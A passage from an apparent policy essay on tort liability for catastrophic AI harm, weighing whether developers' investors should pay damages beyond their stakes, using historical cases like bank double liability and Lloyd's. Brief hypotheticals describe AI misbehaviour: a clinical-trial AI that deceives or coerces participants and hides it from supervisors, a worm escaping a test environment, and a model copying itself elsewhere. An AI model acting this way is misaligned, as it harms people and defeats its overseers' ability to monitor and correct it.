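The directive also makes claims easier to prove. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if a company refuses or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. A company's liability is not reduced when someone else, such as a hacker, contributed to the harm. EU countries can no longer cap total damages for a series of identical products, which the old directive allowed.

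But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. In the power-grid example, the families of patients who died could sue, but a factory that had to close for a month could not. Much of the harm from an accident of that size might therefore fall outside the directive.

### Investors who supply only money

An investor that only buys shares supplies no component, runs no servers and has no general duty to supervise the company. Its best defence against an aiding claim is that it did not know of the wrong, and ordinary financing also usually counts as a routine service. So if the developer's owners were mainly pension funds and index funds, direct liability would leave most of the $800bn in excess damages where it is now.

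Some claimants have begun to name investors as defendants. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT, listed "John Doe Investors 1-10" in the amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*. The Adams estate also sued unnamed investors, according to Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025). California lets claimants sue people whose names they don't yet know and identify them later, so these claimants can add an investor if OpenAI's internal documents show that the investor did something wrong. Listing unknown investors in a complaint is not evidence that any of them did something wrong.

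A large investor such as SoftBank could risk liability by attaching conditions to its money. Investors often pay in instalments that depend on a company meeting targets, and part of SoftBank's 2025 commitment to OpenAI depended on the company's reorganisation, a condition unrelated to safety. But suppose an investor received private test results showing that a model could help attackers shut down power grids, and then refused to pay its next $10bn unless the developer released the model within a month. If such an attack followed, the victims could argue that the investor knew of the danger and substantially assisted the release. They could also compare the investor to the parent in *Forsythe*, although a minority investor that only declined to invest more would have a better defence than a parent that gave orders.

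An investor can avoid nearly all of this risk by leaving release dates to the developer. An investor that receives alarming test results can object in writing or withhold further money until the developer fixes the problem. A small shareholder who bought through the stock market will never see such results and has no realistic prospect of being held directly liable.

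## Evidence from past changes in investors' liability

Investors have not always had limited liability, and courts and legislatures have changed its scope several times. These changes provide some evidence on whether people would still buy shares that exposed them to losses beyond their investment, whether they would pay when called on, and whether their companies would be more careful.

| Investors | What they could owe | Main debts at stake |
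|---|---|---|
| Shareholders of California companies, until 1929–31 | A proportional share of the company's debts | Loans and trade credit |
| American Express shareholders, until 1965 | A proportional share of the company's debts | Traveller's cheques and money orders |
| Shareholders of US national banks, until the 1930s | As much again as the face value of their shares | Deposits |
| Names at Lloyd's of London | Their own share of insurance losses, without limit | Insurance claims |
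| Partners in US investment banks | Everything the bank owed | Losses from trading and from selling new securities |
| Parents of polluting subsidiaries, until 1998 in parts of the US | The cost of cleaning up | Pollution |

Most of these debts were contractual, owed to people who had chosen to deal with the company. The losses were also much smaller than in the earlier example, where a $200bn developer leaves $800bn of damages unpaid. The largest, at Lloyd's, was about £8bn.

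### Share markets without limited liability

California kept unlimited liability longer than any other state. Its rule resembled Hansmann and Kraakman's formula but covered contracts as well as torts. Creditors could sue shareholders without first suing the company. From August 1929 a company could limit its shareholders' liability by adding "Limited" to its name, and in 1931 the legislature made limited liability the general rule.

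Weinstein (2003), in *Share Price Changes and the Arrival of Limited Liability in California*, tested whether limited liability made shares more valuable. If investors had feared having to pay company debts, California shares should have risen as the reform advanced, but he found no sign that they did.

An earlier draft, *Limited Liability in California* (Weinstein 2000), describes the test in detail. It compared the six California companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange with eight similar companies from other states. In the 12 months in which voters or legislators took a significant step towards limited liability, the California shares did better by about 0.2 percentage points a month, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Most companies were also in no hurry to obtain the new protection. Of the six, only Southern California Edison changed its name to get it. Lawyers seem to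 have been the reform's main supporters, and *Limited Liability in California 1928–31* (Weinstein 2005) examines their role.

Six companies are too few to reveal a small effect, and all were oil companies or utilities. The rule was also milder than it sounds, because creditors could agree to waive it and a shareholder's liability for a debt ended after three years. Most importantly, mass injury claims were almost unknown. Weinstein searched for class actions over torts by California companies between 1900 and 1928 and found none. Investors were comfortable with a rule that rarely cost them much, so the episode cannot show what they would have paid for shares in a company that might owe $800bn.

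American Express was a joint stock company whose shareholders had pro rata unlimited liability until it became a corporation in 1965. *The Market for Shares of Companies with Unlimited Liability* (Grossman 1995) studied trading in its shares during the 1950s and found that they changed hands regularly among many kinds of investor and that the market did not regard them as especially risky. According to Carney, the company had as many as 25,000 shareholders.

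In November 1963 the commodities dealer Anthony DeAngelis went bankrupt. An American Express subsidiary had guaranteed that his tanks in New Jersey held about 800 million pounds of vegetable oil, but they mostly held water. *Don't Leave Home Without It* (Weinstein 2005) reports that American Express's share price halved within days, and that by the end of the year the claims were estimated at up to $150m and all the company's shares were worth about $162m. American Express settled for $60m, or $32m after tax, and paid the money itself.

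Professional investors had known about American Express shareholders' unlimited liability and bought the shares anyway. Twenty-five investment funds owned 6.3% of the company shortly before the scandal. During it, some funds sold and others bought more. Weinstein found that the switch to limited liability had little effect on the company's value, though it made the shares less volatile.

This is good evidence against the claim that nobody would trade such shares, but weaker evidence about dangerous companies, because American Express sold financial services, which were unlikely to injure anyone. Even in the scandal, the company argued that it had no legal duty to pay its subsidiary's debts, so creditors would have had to establish the company's liability before they could reach its shareholders.

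Canada's experience is less reassuring. Income trusts are businesses that trade on the stock market and pay most of their earnings to investors. Their investors had unlimited liability until the provinces passed laws to protect them. The change is useful to study because the law imposed it on all 70 trusts in the sample, whereas companies usually choose their own form (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020). Koskinen, Nguyen and Pandes (2021) found that trust prices rose around the legal changes. The trusts then attracted more institutional investors, raised more outside money and invested more, but they also became riskier. The results were stronger for energy trusts, which faced greater potential liability.

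Investors seem to ignore unlimited liability when they are very unlikely to be billed, as in California, and to demand a higher return when the risk is real, as in Canada. AI developers probably resemble the Canadian energy trusts more than the California utilities, so under pro rata liability their shares would still trade, but raising money would cost them more.

Older markets functioned under even harsher rules. Hansmann and Kraakman note that England had almost 1,000 joint stock companies by 1844, some with thousands of shareholders, although any shareholder could owe all of a company's debts. In Scotland, according to Carney, banks with unlimited liability held most of the industry's assets. They gave depositors a list of their shareholders but no information about their assets. This fits Easterbrook and Fischel's prediction that everyone would watch shareholders' wealth under joint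 and several liability. But limited-liability banks were ten times as large on average, and the unlimited banks all adopted limited liability once they were allowed to.

### Whether bank shareholders paid

Under double liability, a shareholder in a failed bank could lose her investment and also owe up to the face value of her shares. If her shares had a face value of $100, the official winding up the bank could demand up to another $100 from her. Congress applied this rule to national banks in the 1860s, and many states applied it to the banks they regulated.

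The government's records of failed national banks are the best evidence on whether shareholders pay. *Shareholder Double Liability and Depositor Losses in Failed National Banks* (Tufts and Tufts 2021) reports that officials demanded a total of $181m from shareholders and collected $95m, or 52%. That money made up 16% of what depositors and other unsecured creditors received. Carney cites a similar rate, 50.8%, from the law professors Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller, who considered it a success because many of the shareholders were probably insolvent.

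Collection rates varied widely around the average. In a tenth of the failures, officials collected less than 18% of what they demanded, and in another tenth they collected more than 85%. The rate was 16% in the District of Columbia and 85% in Delaware.

Congress had not specified how to collect the money, so the courts worked out the details over several decades. In doing so, they dealt with many of the problems that Hansmann and Kraakman later discussed. A shareholder who sold her shares generally remained liable until the bank recorded the new owner. Parents could not escape liability by putting shares in their children's names.

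Under one of these rulings, a shareholder who owed $100 and had $100 on deposit at the failed bank could not cancel one against the other. She had to pay the $100 in full and then wait with the other depositors for whatever they recovered. If courts treated AI developers the same way, a strategic investor such as Amazon could not subtract Anthropic's unpaid computing bills from what it owed as a shareholder.

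If investors in the earlier example paid 52% of the $800bn, they would contribute $416bn. With the developer's own $200bn, the owners could lose $616bn. The $3bn precaution lowers the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.4%, so it would cut their expected loss by 0.6% of that sum, or about $3.7bn, and be worth buying. If investors paid only 18%, they would contribute $144bn and the owners could lose $344bn. The precaution would then cut the expected loss by about $2.1bn, and the developer would still reject it.

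Neither percentage applies neatly to AI. A bank shareholder could never owe more than the face value of her shares, while an investor in the example would owe four times what their stake had been worth. But Microsoft and Amazon are far richer and much easier to find than the typical owner of a failed bank in the 1930s.

Creditors could not always enforce California's rule against foreign shareholders. Weinstein recounts that in 1905 the English courts refused to make an English shareholder of an English mining company pay under it. Almost 90 years later, Grundfest warned that risky shares would end up with investors like this one.

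Double liability also had a political weakness. During the Great Depression, many shareholders received bills just as they lost their savings and jobs, and most had played no part in running the bank. *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) describes the resentment that followed. Congress created deposit insurance and soon allowed banks to drop double liability. An AI catastrophe that damaged the whole economy could create similar pressure to forgive shareholders, and investors who expected that would have less reason to worry about liability beforehand.

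### Lloyd's Names

The largest modern test of unlimited liability took place at Lloyd's, a London insurance market. Wealthy individuals called Names supplied the capital by joining syndicates that sold insurance. Each Name received a share of her syndicate's profits and owed the same share of its losses, with everything she owned at risk. She did not have to cover other Names who failed to pay, so this was a form of pro rata liability.

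Lloyd's had more than 32,000 Names by 1988. Over the next few years, it lost about £8bn. Part of this came from storms and accidents, including the Piper Alpha oil platform explosion. Much of the rest came from American asbestos and pollution claims on policies that syndicates had sold decades earlier.

Many of the people who paid for the asbestos claims had not been Names when Lloyd's sold the policies. Each syndicate lasted for one year, and normally closed its accounts two years later by paying a newer syndicate to take over its remaining risks. Someone who joined in the 1980s could therefore owe money on insurance from the 1940s. The newer syndicate was supposed to charge enough to cover the old risks, but nobody had foreseen how large the asbestos claims would be, so it charged far too little. Hansmann and Kraakman's liability dates depend on a similar assumption, that people who sell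 their shares before a disaster will already have paid for the risk by accepting a lower price.

Thousands of Names refused to pay. Some sued the agents who had managed their money, and in 1994 the High Court found that the underwriters of the Gooda Walker syndicates had been negligent. Others accused Lloyd's of hiding the asbestos problem from new recruits, but the English courts eventually rejected that claim.

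Lloyd's settled most of the disputes in 1996. It offered the Names about £3.2bn in cash and cancelled debts, funded partly by brokers, auditors and the agents' insurers. In return, the Names had to drop their lawsuits and pay a final premium to Equitas, a new company that took over the claims on all policies from before 1993. About 95% accepted. Lloyd's sued those who refused, and American courts enforced the resulting English judgments against Names in the United States.

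Subtracting the £3.2bn from the £8bn of losses suggests that the Names themselves bore roughly 60%. This is approximate because estimates of the old claims kept changing and Lloyd's would never have collected some of the debts it cancelled. Equitas kept paying the policyholders, and in 2007 a subsidiary of Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway took on Equitas's remaining risks.

Lloyd's had advantages that a court pursuing an AI developer's shareholders would lack. Names had agreed in writing to unlimited liability and to let English courts settle disputes. They had also proved they had a minimum amount of wealth and left deposits with Lloyd's. Even so, Lloyd's needed years of litigation and a large discount to collect from them. To avoid repeating the experience, it admitted investors with limited liability from 1994 and stopped accepting new Names with unlimited liability in 2003.

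The episode also gives reason to doubt that unlimited liability improves safety. The threat of losing everything did not make the syndicates careful, because most Names knew little about the policies they were backing and left the decisions to agents, who earned fees and a share of the profits.

### Whether banks took fewer risks

Double liability should have made banks safer, because their shareholders had more to lose. Aldunate and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that it did. They studied about 4,200 state-regulated banks in the Great Depression, comparing banks whose shareholders had limited liability with banks of similar size under double liability in a neighbouring state. They paired states within the same Federal Reserve district because the regional Reserve banks responded to the crisis differently.

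Banks with limited liability were 29% more likely to get into serious trouble. They were 20% more likely to close permanently and 69% more likely to be taken over by another bank, which at the time was often a sign of failure. Aldunate and colleagues also looked at national banks, which had double liability everywhere, to check that the local economy was not responsible, and the result held.

This study isolates the effect on behaviour unusually well. Shareholders paid only after a bank had failed, so their money could not have kept it open. The most likely explanation is that their fear of having to pay made the bank more cautious, although depositors at banks with limited liability may also have been quicker to panic.

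Anderson, Barth and Choi (2018), in *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline*, reached a more sceptical conclusion by comparing banks in New York, which had double liability, with banks in New Jersey, where state banks had limited liability. Before the Depression, the two groups held similar amounts of cash and capital. During it, banks with limited liability lost an extra 2.75 percentage points of their deposits every six months. Anderson and colleagues argue that double liability made depositors feel safe, so they stopped watching their banks, and that this cancelled out the shareholders' extra caution.

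The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Aldunate and colleagues also found that the banks with limited liability had not borrowed more or held less cash before the Depression. They suspect the extra risk lay in the quality of the loans, which a balance sheet does not show. Unlike the other study, they interpret the lost deposits as a sign that customers were leaving weaker banks. Their interpretation is more convincing because actual failures are better evidence of risk than cash holdings are.

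Earlier findings were mixed. According to the review by Aldunate and colleagues, the economic historian Richard Grossman found that banks in limited-liability states failed more often in normal times but less often in crises. Goodspeed found almost the reverse for banks before 1863.

The argument about depositors suggests a problem with Hansmann and Kraakman's proposal. Because the proposal would pay lenders and suppliers before victims, lenders would have less reason to check whether a developer was safe, much as depositors had less reason to check on a bank when its shareholders were liable for its debts. Protecting people injured by an AI model would not make them less careful, since they were never monitoring the developer.

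Double liability may also have encouraged owners to close weak banks early. Tufts and Tufts count 5,907 national banks that closed voluntarily by 1937, more than 40% of all those ever chartered. Researchers have concluded that many owners closed their banks while the banks could still repay depositors, to avoid owing money themselves. Bank managers often owned many of the shares and could see trouble coming. An AI developer might get no such warning, because a single release could bankrupt a healthy company within a week.

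### Hazardous industries

Ringleb and Wiggins found that small firms multiplied in hazardous industries, which is the best-known evidence that businesses reorganise to avoid tort claims. They concluded that lawsuits may be a poor way to control long-term hazards. Hansmann and Kraakman concluded instead that lawsuits would work better if shareholders in these small companies were personally liable for tort claims.

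Companies have sometimes been open about this motive. Hansmann and Kraakman cite the tobacco company Philip Morris, which created a holding company partly to protect each of its businesses from the liabilities of the others. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, Shell announced plans to have independent contractors carry its crude oil. These examples show that large companies pay attention to who will owe damages, but neither the examples nor a count of new firms shows that more accidents followed.

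In *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), Pat Akey and Ian Appel studied how a parent company's liability affects its subsidiaries' toxic emissions. Before the Supreme Court decided *Bestfoods* in 1998, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent had to pay for cleaning up its subsidiary's pollution. The decision gave parents more protection in some parts of the country and changed little in others, where the courts already applied a similar rule. Akey and Appel compared emissions in the two groups of regions before and after the ruling.

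Where parent companies gained protection, their subsidiaries' emissions rose by 5% to 9%. The increase seems to have come from plants spending less on equipment that reduces pollution, not from higher production. This closely matches the judgment-proof problem.

This study is the most relevant of these to AI laboratories inside larger groups. It concerns harm to outsiders, and the companies did not choose the change in the law. If a parent's liability affects how much a chemical plant spends on filters, it could also affect how much a laboratory spends on safety testing. But the effect was modest, and it involved routine pollution that managers could measure every year. A company may respond much less to a 1% chance of a disaster that has never happened. The study also concerns parents that control their subsidiaries, so it provides little evidence about minority investors such as Amazon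 and Google.

### When investment banks stopped being partnerships

For much of the twentieth century, the partners who ran American investment banks were personally liable for the banks' debts. The New York Stock Exchange helped preserve this arrangement by refusing to admit corporations until 1953 and publicly traded ones until 1970. From the 1970s, many banks adopted limited liability.

*Limited Liability in Investment Banking and Firms' Access to Capital* (Diao, Golubov and Pandes, 2026) examined how banks behaved after they switched, comparing them with banks of similar standing that did not. An investment bank that underwrites a share sale typically buys the shares at a fixed price and resells them, so it loses money if investors will not pay that price. Investors may also sue it if the share price later collapses.

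The banks that switched began accepting riskier clients. The companies they took public were younger and more often in technology, and their share prices were more volatile afterwards. The average credit rating of the companies whose bonds they sold fell by about one notch. No such difference had existed before the switch.

Existing clients were worse off. Their shares fell by 0.4% on average when their bank announced its plans, and smaller clients cut their investment by 12% to 14% in later years. However, Diao and colleagues found no evidence that the banks examined their clients less carefully. New share sales took just as long to prepare, and the companies were no more likely to fail later.

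The banks chose to switch, so the study cannot prove that limited liability caused the change in risk-taking. A bank that already planned to take more risk would have had good reason to protect its partners first. Diao and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the results, because the banks mainly wanted more capital for their trading businesses. They also did not find the same pattern among banks that sold shares to the public without changing their liability.

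Taking on riskier clients does not necessarily harm outsiders. A young technology company needs somebody to sell its shares, and a partnership that refuses may be too cautious. The Canadian trusts also became riskier, while investing more and earning higher profits. Removing liability can therefore encourage both useful and harmful risks, and these studies do not separate them.

Unlike most shareholders, the partners also made the decisions themselves. Aldunate and colleagues cite a similar finding from New England in the 1870s, where banks whose managers had less personal liability made riskier loans and lost more in the crash of 1873. The nearest equivalents at AI developers are Musk at SpaceX and the founders of Anthropic, rather than an index fund or a cloud company without a vote.

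## Whether investor liability would deter catastrophic risk

Some of the banks and chemical companies in these studies took fewer risks when their owners had more to lose, but none of them could have caused a worldwide catastrophe. For investor liability to prevent one at an AI developer, five things would have to be true:

1. A court would hold the developer liable for the harm.
2. Victims could reach enough of the investors' money, compared with the size of the harm.
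3. Investors would foresee the risk and take it into account.
4. Investors could change what the developer does.
5. The investors' money would survive the catastrophe.

If any one of these were completely false, the liability would deter nothing.

### Whether the developer would lose in court

Shareholders owe excess damages only if the developer is liable. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes three scenarios in which existing law could plausibly hold the developer liable. In the first, researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which escapes from the test environment and spreads to millions of machines. In the second, a user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. In the third, a criminal writes the worm using a model that the developer released without effective safeguards.

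Misuse by a criminal, much like the earlier example of attackers who use a model to shut down a power grid, is the hardest case for victims. Courts often excuse defendants who could not have foreseen the misuse. Developers have publicly warned about misuse, so they would struggle to call it unforeseeable. But some courts have protected gun makers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, and van der Merwe and colleagues think states could differ in the same way over AI. Judges also sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider it unfair, and they might do so more readily if millions of pension savers would have to pay.

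Victims must also prove that the model caused the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, and that developers, app builders and users share responsibility. Proving causation is probably harder for someone whose bank password is stolen than for the victims of a disaster that investigators study for years.

The chance of losing in court has a large effect on deterrence. In the earlier example, the $3bn precaution would save the developer's owners $6bn on average if they were certain to pay for all the harm. If they had an even chance of winning in court, it would save them $3bn, which is what it costs. If they expected to win more often than not, they would skip the precaution no matter how much money victims could reach.

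Strict liability, which the Future of Life Institute's model bill would impose, would improve the victims' chances. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that strict liability is necessary because a developer is negligent only if it failed to take reasonable precautions, and for some dangers no known precaution works. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, replies that a court can treat the release itself as negligent. He cites a Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan is probably right about the law, but a jury might still find a release reasonable. He accepts that releasing a model with dangerous hacking abilities could do more good than harm if it mainly helped people defend their systems.

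### How much investors would have to pay

Let *c* be the collectible fraction of the $800bn excess damages. An accident would then cost the owners $200bn plus *c* × $800bn. The precaution lowers the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.4%, so it is worth buying when:

0.006 × ($200bn + *c* × $800bn) ≥ $3bn

Investors must therefore supply at least $300bn, which makes the minimum value of *c* 37.5%.

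A negligence rule could lower that minimum. If a court would accept the $3bn precaution as reasonable care, owners who bought it would not be liable. They would therefore compare its cost with their expected liability from the whole 1% risk, and a collectible fraction of 12.5% would be enough to justify buying it. But victims would receive nothing if the accident happened anyway.

Ramakrishnan uses this effect to argue that negligence liability gives better incentives than strict liability when a developer cannot pay for all the harm. He imagines a developer with $5bn that could cause $200bn of damage and must choose among three safety programmes. The table adds the cost of each programme to the average damages the owners would pay under strict liability.

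| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Total cost with limited liability | Total cost if investors can pay everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100m | $4bn |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m | $2.01bn |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $1.05bn |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $400m |

With limited liability, the owners do best with the basic programme. If a court treated the advanced programme as reasonable care, they would switch to it, because their total cost would be $50m. Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence rule would also give them a significant incentive to choose the comprehensive programme, but on his figures that incentive would be too weak, because owners who can keep their expected cost to $60m will not spend $200m to avoid liability. If investors could pay the full $200bn, the comprehensive programme would be the cheapest even under strict liability.

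Investor liability has the same weakness at a larger scale. Suppose the accident in the main example would do $20tn of harm, and victims could recover $3tn from the developer and its investors together. The precaution would reduce expected harm by $120bn but would reduce the owners' expected liability by only $18bn. The owners would still spend $3bn on it, but they would reject any equally effective precaution costing between $18bn and $120bn. A long delay to a leading model might cost that much.

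The cap also affects how the developer releases a model. Ramakrishnan describes a developer choosing between a release with a 1% risk of $1tn in damage and a more profitable one with a 1% risk of $5tn. If the developer has less than $1tn, strict liability gives it no reason to prefer the safer release. If victims could reach $3tn, the safer release would save the owners $20bn on average, half the $40bn it would save society.

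Whether $3tn is realistic depends mainly on a few technology companies. Trout found in July 2025 that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars and a market value in the low trillions. The table shows what three strategic investors would owe under pro rata liability if the $200bn developer had the same shareholders as Anthropic or OpenAI.

| Investor | Stake | Bill after $1tn of harm | Bill after $20tn of harm |
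|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, in Anthropic | 14.6% | $117bn | $2.9tn |
| Google, in Anthropic | 13.4% | $107bn | $2.7tn |
| Microsoft, in OpenAI | 23.5% | $188bn | $4.7tn |

All three could probably pay the smaller bill by borrowing or selling new shares. The larger bill would be comparable to each company's entire market value, which no company can fully turn into cash. Under Hansmann and Kraakman's proposal, the unpaid part would pass to the investors' own shareholders. That would add a great deal of money to the pool, but the trustee would have to bill a large share of stock market investors.

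Insurance would add very little. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20bn of cover, and existing policies almost certainly exclude failures of critical infrastructure, such as the power grid.

Trout doubts that a lack of money is the main reason developers take too little care. He does not think Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20bn, or even $80bn, in cash in case of an accident. This is a reasonable guess about sums of that size, which the largest developers can now pay anyway. It is less convincing for an $800bn bill to Microsoft and other investors, who may not share the founders' ambitions.

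### Whether investors would foresee the risk

Hansmann and Kraakman expected managers to learn from share prices when their conduct was dangerous. In the main example, the precaution reduces average excess damages by $4.8bn. Deutscher reported that investors valued OpenAI at $1.25tn, so the reduction is less than 0.4% of the company's value. Technology shares often move by more than that in a day for no obvious reason, so the signal would be easy to miss.

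A large investor would have a stronger reason to examine the risk. The precaution would reduce the expected liability of an investor with a 23.5% stake by about $1.1bn, which could pay for a large team of safety reviewers. If investor liability works at AI developers, it will probably be more because a few large shareholders investigate the risk than because the whole market prices it accurately.

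Even big shareholders may underestimate the danger. Trout reviews research showing that people often treat very small probabilities as zero and judge a risk by how easily they can recall an example. Companies make the same mistakes, although older firms in industries that have already had disasters do better. Frontier AI is young and has not had a disaster on this scale. Its shareholders are also likely to be more optimistic than most people, because someone who expects a catastrophe is less likely to buy the shares. If investors believed that the precaution would cut the risk from 0.01% to 0.004%, they would value it at no more than $60m and refuse to spend $3bn on it, even if they were fully liable.

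Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, regard disagreement about AI risk as a reason to prefer liability. Legislators don't have to agree on how large a risk is, because companies pay only if harm occurs. This could make a liability law easier to pass, but it doesn't make the law a better deterrent, because overconfident investors would accept the liability and carry on as before.

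Investors also need information that developers may not give them. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that many AI laboratories disclose too little about their safety measures, testing and governance. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's share-sale filing, meant to warn investors about risks, mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger considerably.

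Liability could make developers more secretive. Ramakrishnan points out that a company that tests for a danger creates evidence for people who later sue it. If the tests show that it knew of the danger, it may also owe punitive damages, which go beyond the victims' losses. Pro rata liability at least gives shareholders no reason to avoid the test results, because they would owe the same amount whether or not they had seen them. Direct liability is worse in this respect, since an investor's knowledge can be part of the case against that investor.

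Investors might also expect a government rescue because, as Trout notes, governments cannot credibly promise to let an essential industry fail or to leave disaster victims without help.

### What investors could monitor and change

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists safety tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility, including checking training data for security weaknesses, researching how to control models, making safeguards hard to bypass and watching for illicit requests. An investor could not do this work itself, but it could ask for evidence that the developer had done it.

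| Question | What an investor could check | What it might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Did testing finish before the release? | The test plan, dates and results | Dangers that the tests did not cover |
| How much effort goes into safety? | Staff numbers and computing budgets | Whether the research is any good |
| Do the safeguards work? | Results from outside testers | Attacks that nobody has tried |
| Has the model already caused harm? | Incident reports and user complaints | Incidents that nobody noticed |

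The timing of safety tests would be the easiest thing for investors to monitor. Ramakrishnan cites complaints alleging that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google model. An investor with the right to see the original schedule would notice such a change without understanding the model.

The quality of the tests is much harder to judge. Most leading experts work for the developers. Former employees of the developers founded many of the independent testing organisations, and some of these founders may still own shares in their old companies. The organisations also depend on the developers for access. A large investor could help by making access for outside testers a condition of investing. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as accepting evaluators who work inside the company, so Anthropic's shareholders might be able to rely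 on those evaluators' reports.

Monitoring would not reveal a danger that nobody knows how to detect. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues, in discussing people who use AI agents, that liability does not deter harm that would have been impracticable to prevent. This is only partly true of investors, because a shareholder who cannot make a project safer can still refuse to fund it or delay funding until better tests exist.

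Refusing to invest is also the main way Amazon and Google could influence Anthropic, since they have no general vote. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing shows $417bn of future leases for computing power and infrastructure. With bills that large, Anthropic may need its investors again. But it has nearly $250bn in hand after its share sale, so a threat to withhold money would have little effect for some time. Anthropic could also turn to less worried investors.

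Competition may influence a developer more than its investors' demands do, because work to prevent rare catastrophes wins no customers. Trout describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a company can fail because of accident costs or low profits. A company threatened mainly by accident costs may take more care than society needs, while one threatened mainly by low profits takes even less care than an ordinary judgment-proof company. A start-up that will run out of money if it falls behind its rivals probably belongs to the second group, and making its shareholders liable would not remove the threat of falling behind.

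According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says in its filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI, and that it will slow down only if the whole industry does. An investor in only one developer has the same reason not to want that developer to slow down alone. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so they would be liable for an accident at either company and would lose less if one overtook the other. That would give them good reason to press both to slow down, but antitrust law might stop them. Ball warns that developers could break it merely by sharing safety information with each other.

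### When the catastrophe destroys investors' wealth

A disaster large enough to bankrupt a leading developer would probably also reduce other companies' share prices. Suppose investors could ordinarily pay $480bn of the $800bn, a collectible fraction of 60%. If the accident reduced their wealth by 40%, they could pay only $288bn, or 36%. If they all sold shares at once to raise the money, prices would fall further and victims would collect less.

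A collectible fraction of 36% is just below the 37.5% minimum, but the precaution would still be worth buying because the accident would cost investors $480bn, with $192bn lost in the crash and $288bn paid to victims. A market crash therefore reduces victims' compensation more than it weakens deterrence, as long as investors realise that the developer's decisions could cause one.

Microsoft shows how closely an investor's wealth can depend on the developer. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI would be worth roughly $290bn at OpenAI's reported valuation. If an accident bankrupted OpenAI, Microsoft could lose that stake just as the $188bn bill arrived. It could also lose OpenAI as a customer, which Bishop reports brings it more revenue than Xbox does.

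The period between an accident and the judgment is also dangerous. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer facing ruin may "gamble for resurrection" by racing to build a more powerful model that could earn enough to save it. A company that is already bankrupt has little more to lose if the gamble causes a second disaster. Investor liability would reduce this temptation for shareholders who still have money, but not for a founder who has lost everything and still controls the company.

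In the worst cases, no one could collect a judgment. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil identifies three kinds of harm that ordinary damages cannot deter: human extinction, a disaster that stops the legal system from working, and a harm too expensive for anyone to pay for. US regulators value a life at about $10m, so a million deaths would count as $10tn of harm. Courts usually award less, partly because they do not count what victims' lives were worth to the victims.

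Investor liability would help only with harms that cost more than the developer could pay. If everyone died, nobody could sue, so it would make no difference whether shareholders' liability was limited. The owners would still have their own lives at stake, but those are a tiny part of the total loss. Trout suggests that precautions against smaller catastrophes could also make extinction less likely, to the extent that the two risks are related. Better security, for example, could plausibly stop both a thief from stealing a model and a model from copying itself elsewhere.

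### Whether diversified owners already bear the loss

An investor who owns a small part of every large company would lose money in a worldwide disaster even under current law. Suppose the $20tn accident reduced the value of other companies by $8tn. The precaution would save their shareholders $48bn on average, far more than the $18bn it would save owners with $3tn at stake through liability. If the developer's shareholders were all this diversified, they would already want the precaution.

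The prospect of losses on their other shares gives investors much less reason to prevent smaller disasters. If an AI system caused $1tn of harm by killing many people in one region, share prices elsewhere might hardly change. Share prices also leave out much of the harm, including grief, damaged homes and costs to governments. Investor liability would therefore add most to deterrence when an accident costs more than the developer can pay but does not damage the whole economy.

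Diversified owners also have little power over the leading developers. Anthropic's founders and Musk control their companies and have their wealth concentrated in them. An index fund that spent $10m investigating a developer would pay the whole cost, while nearly all the benefit would go to other people. The fund might not even want the developer to slow down, because AI could raise profits at many other companies it owns.

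### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. Weil (2024) therefore proposes in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that developers pay for catastrophes that could have happened but did not.

He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces them and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10m in total. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1tn, an expected cost of $2bn. Dividing that among the participants gives each of them $20m in punitive damages, on top of $100,000 in compensation.

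Weil would have the jury consider how much risk the developer took of causing harm too large to insure, and whether preventing the accident in the case would also have made such a catastrophe less likely. He suggests assuming a low limit on insurable harm at first, since he understands that policies now stop at around $10bn. A developer that could prove it had $100bn of cover would have its limit raised to that amount.

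The example is exact only if a dangerous system is almost certain to cause a near miss. If only one in four dangerous systems does, each award must be four times as large to have the same effect. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $20tn catastrophe, so the expected harm is $200bn. If it has a 25% chance of first causing a small accident that reveals the danger, the award would have to be $800bn. The table shows how the $3bn precaution, which cuts the risk of catastrophe to 0.4%, would affect what the $200bn developer and its shareholders expect to pay after a near miss.

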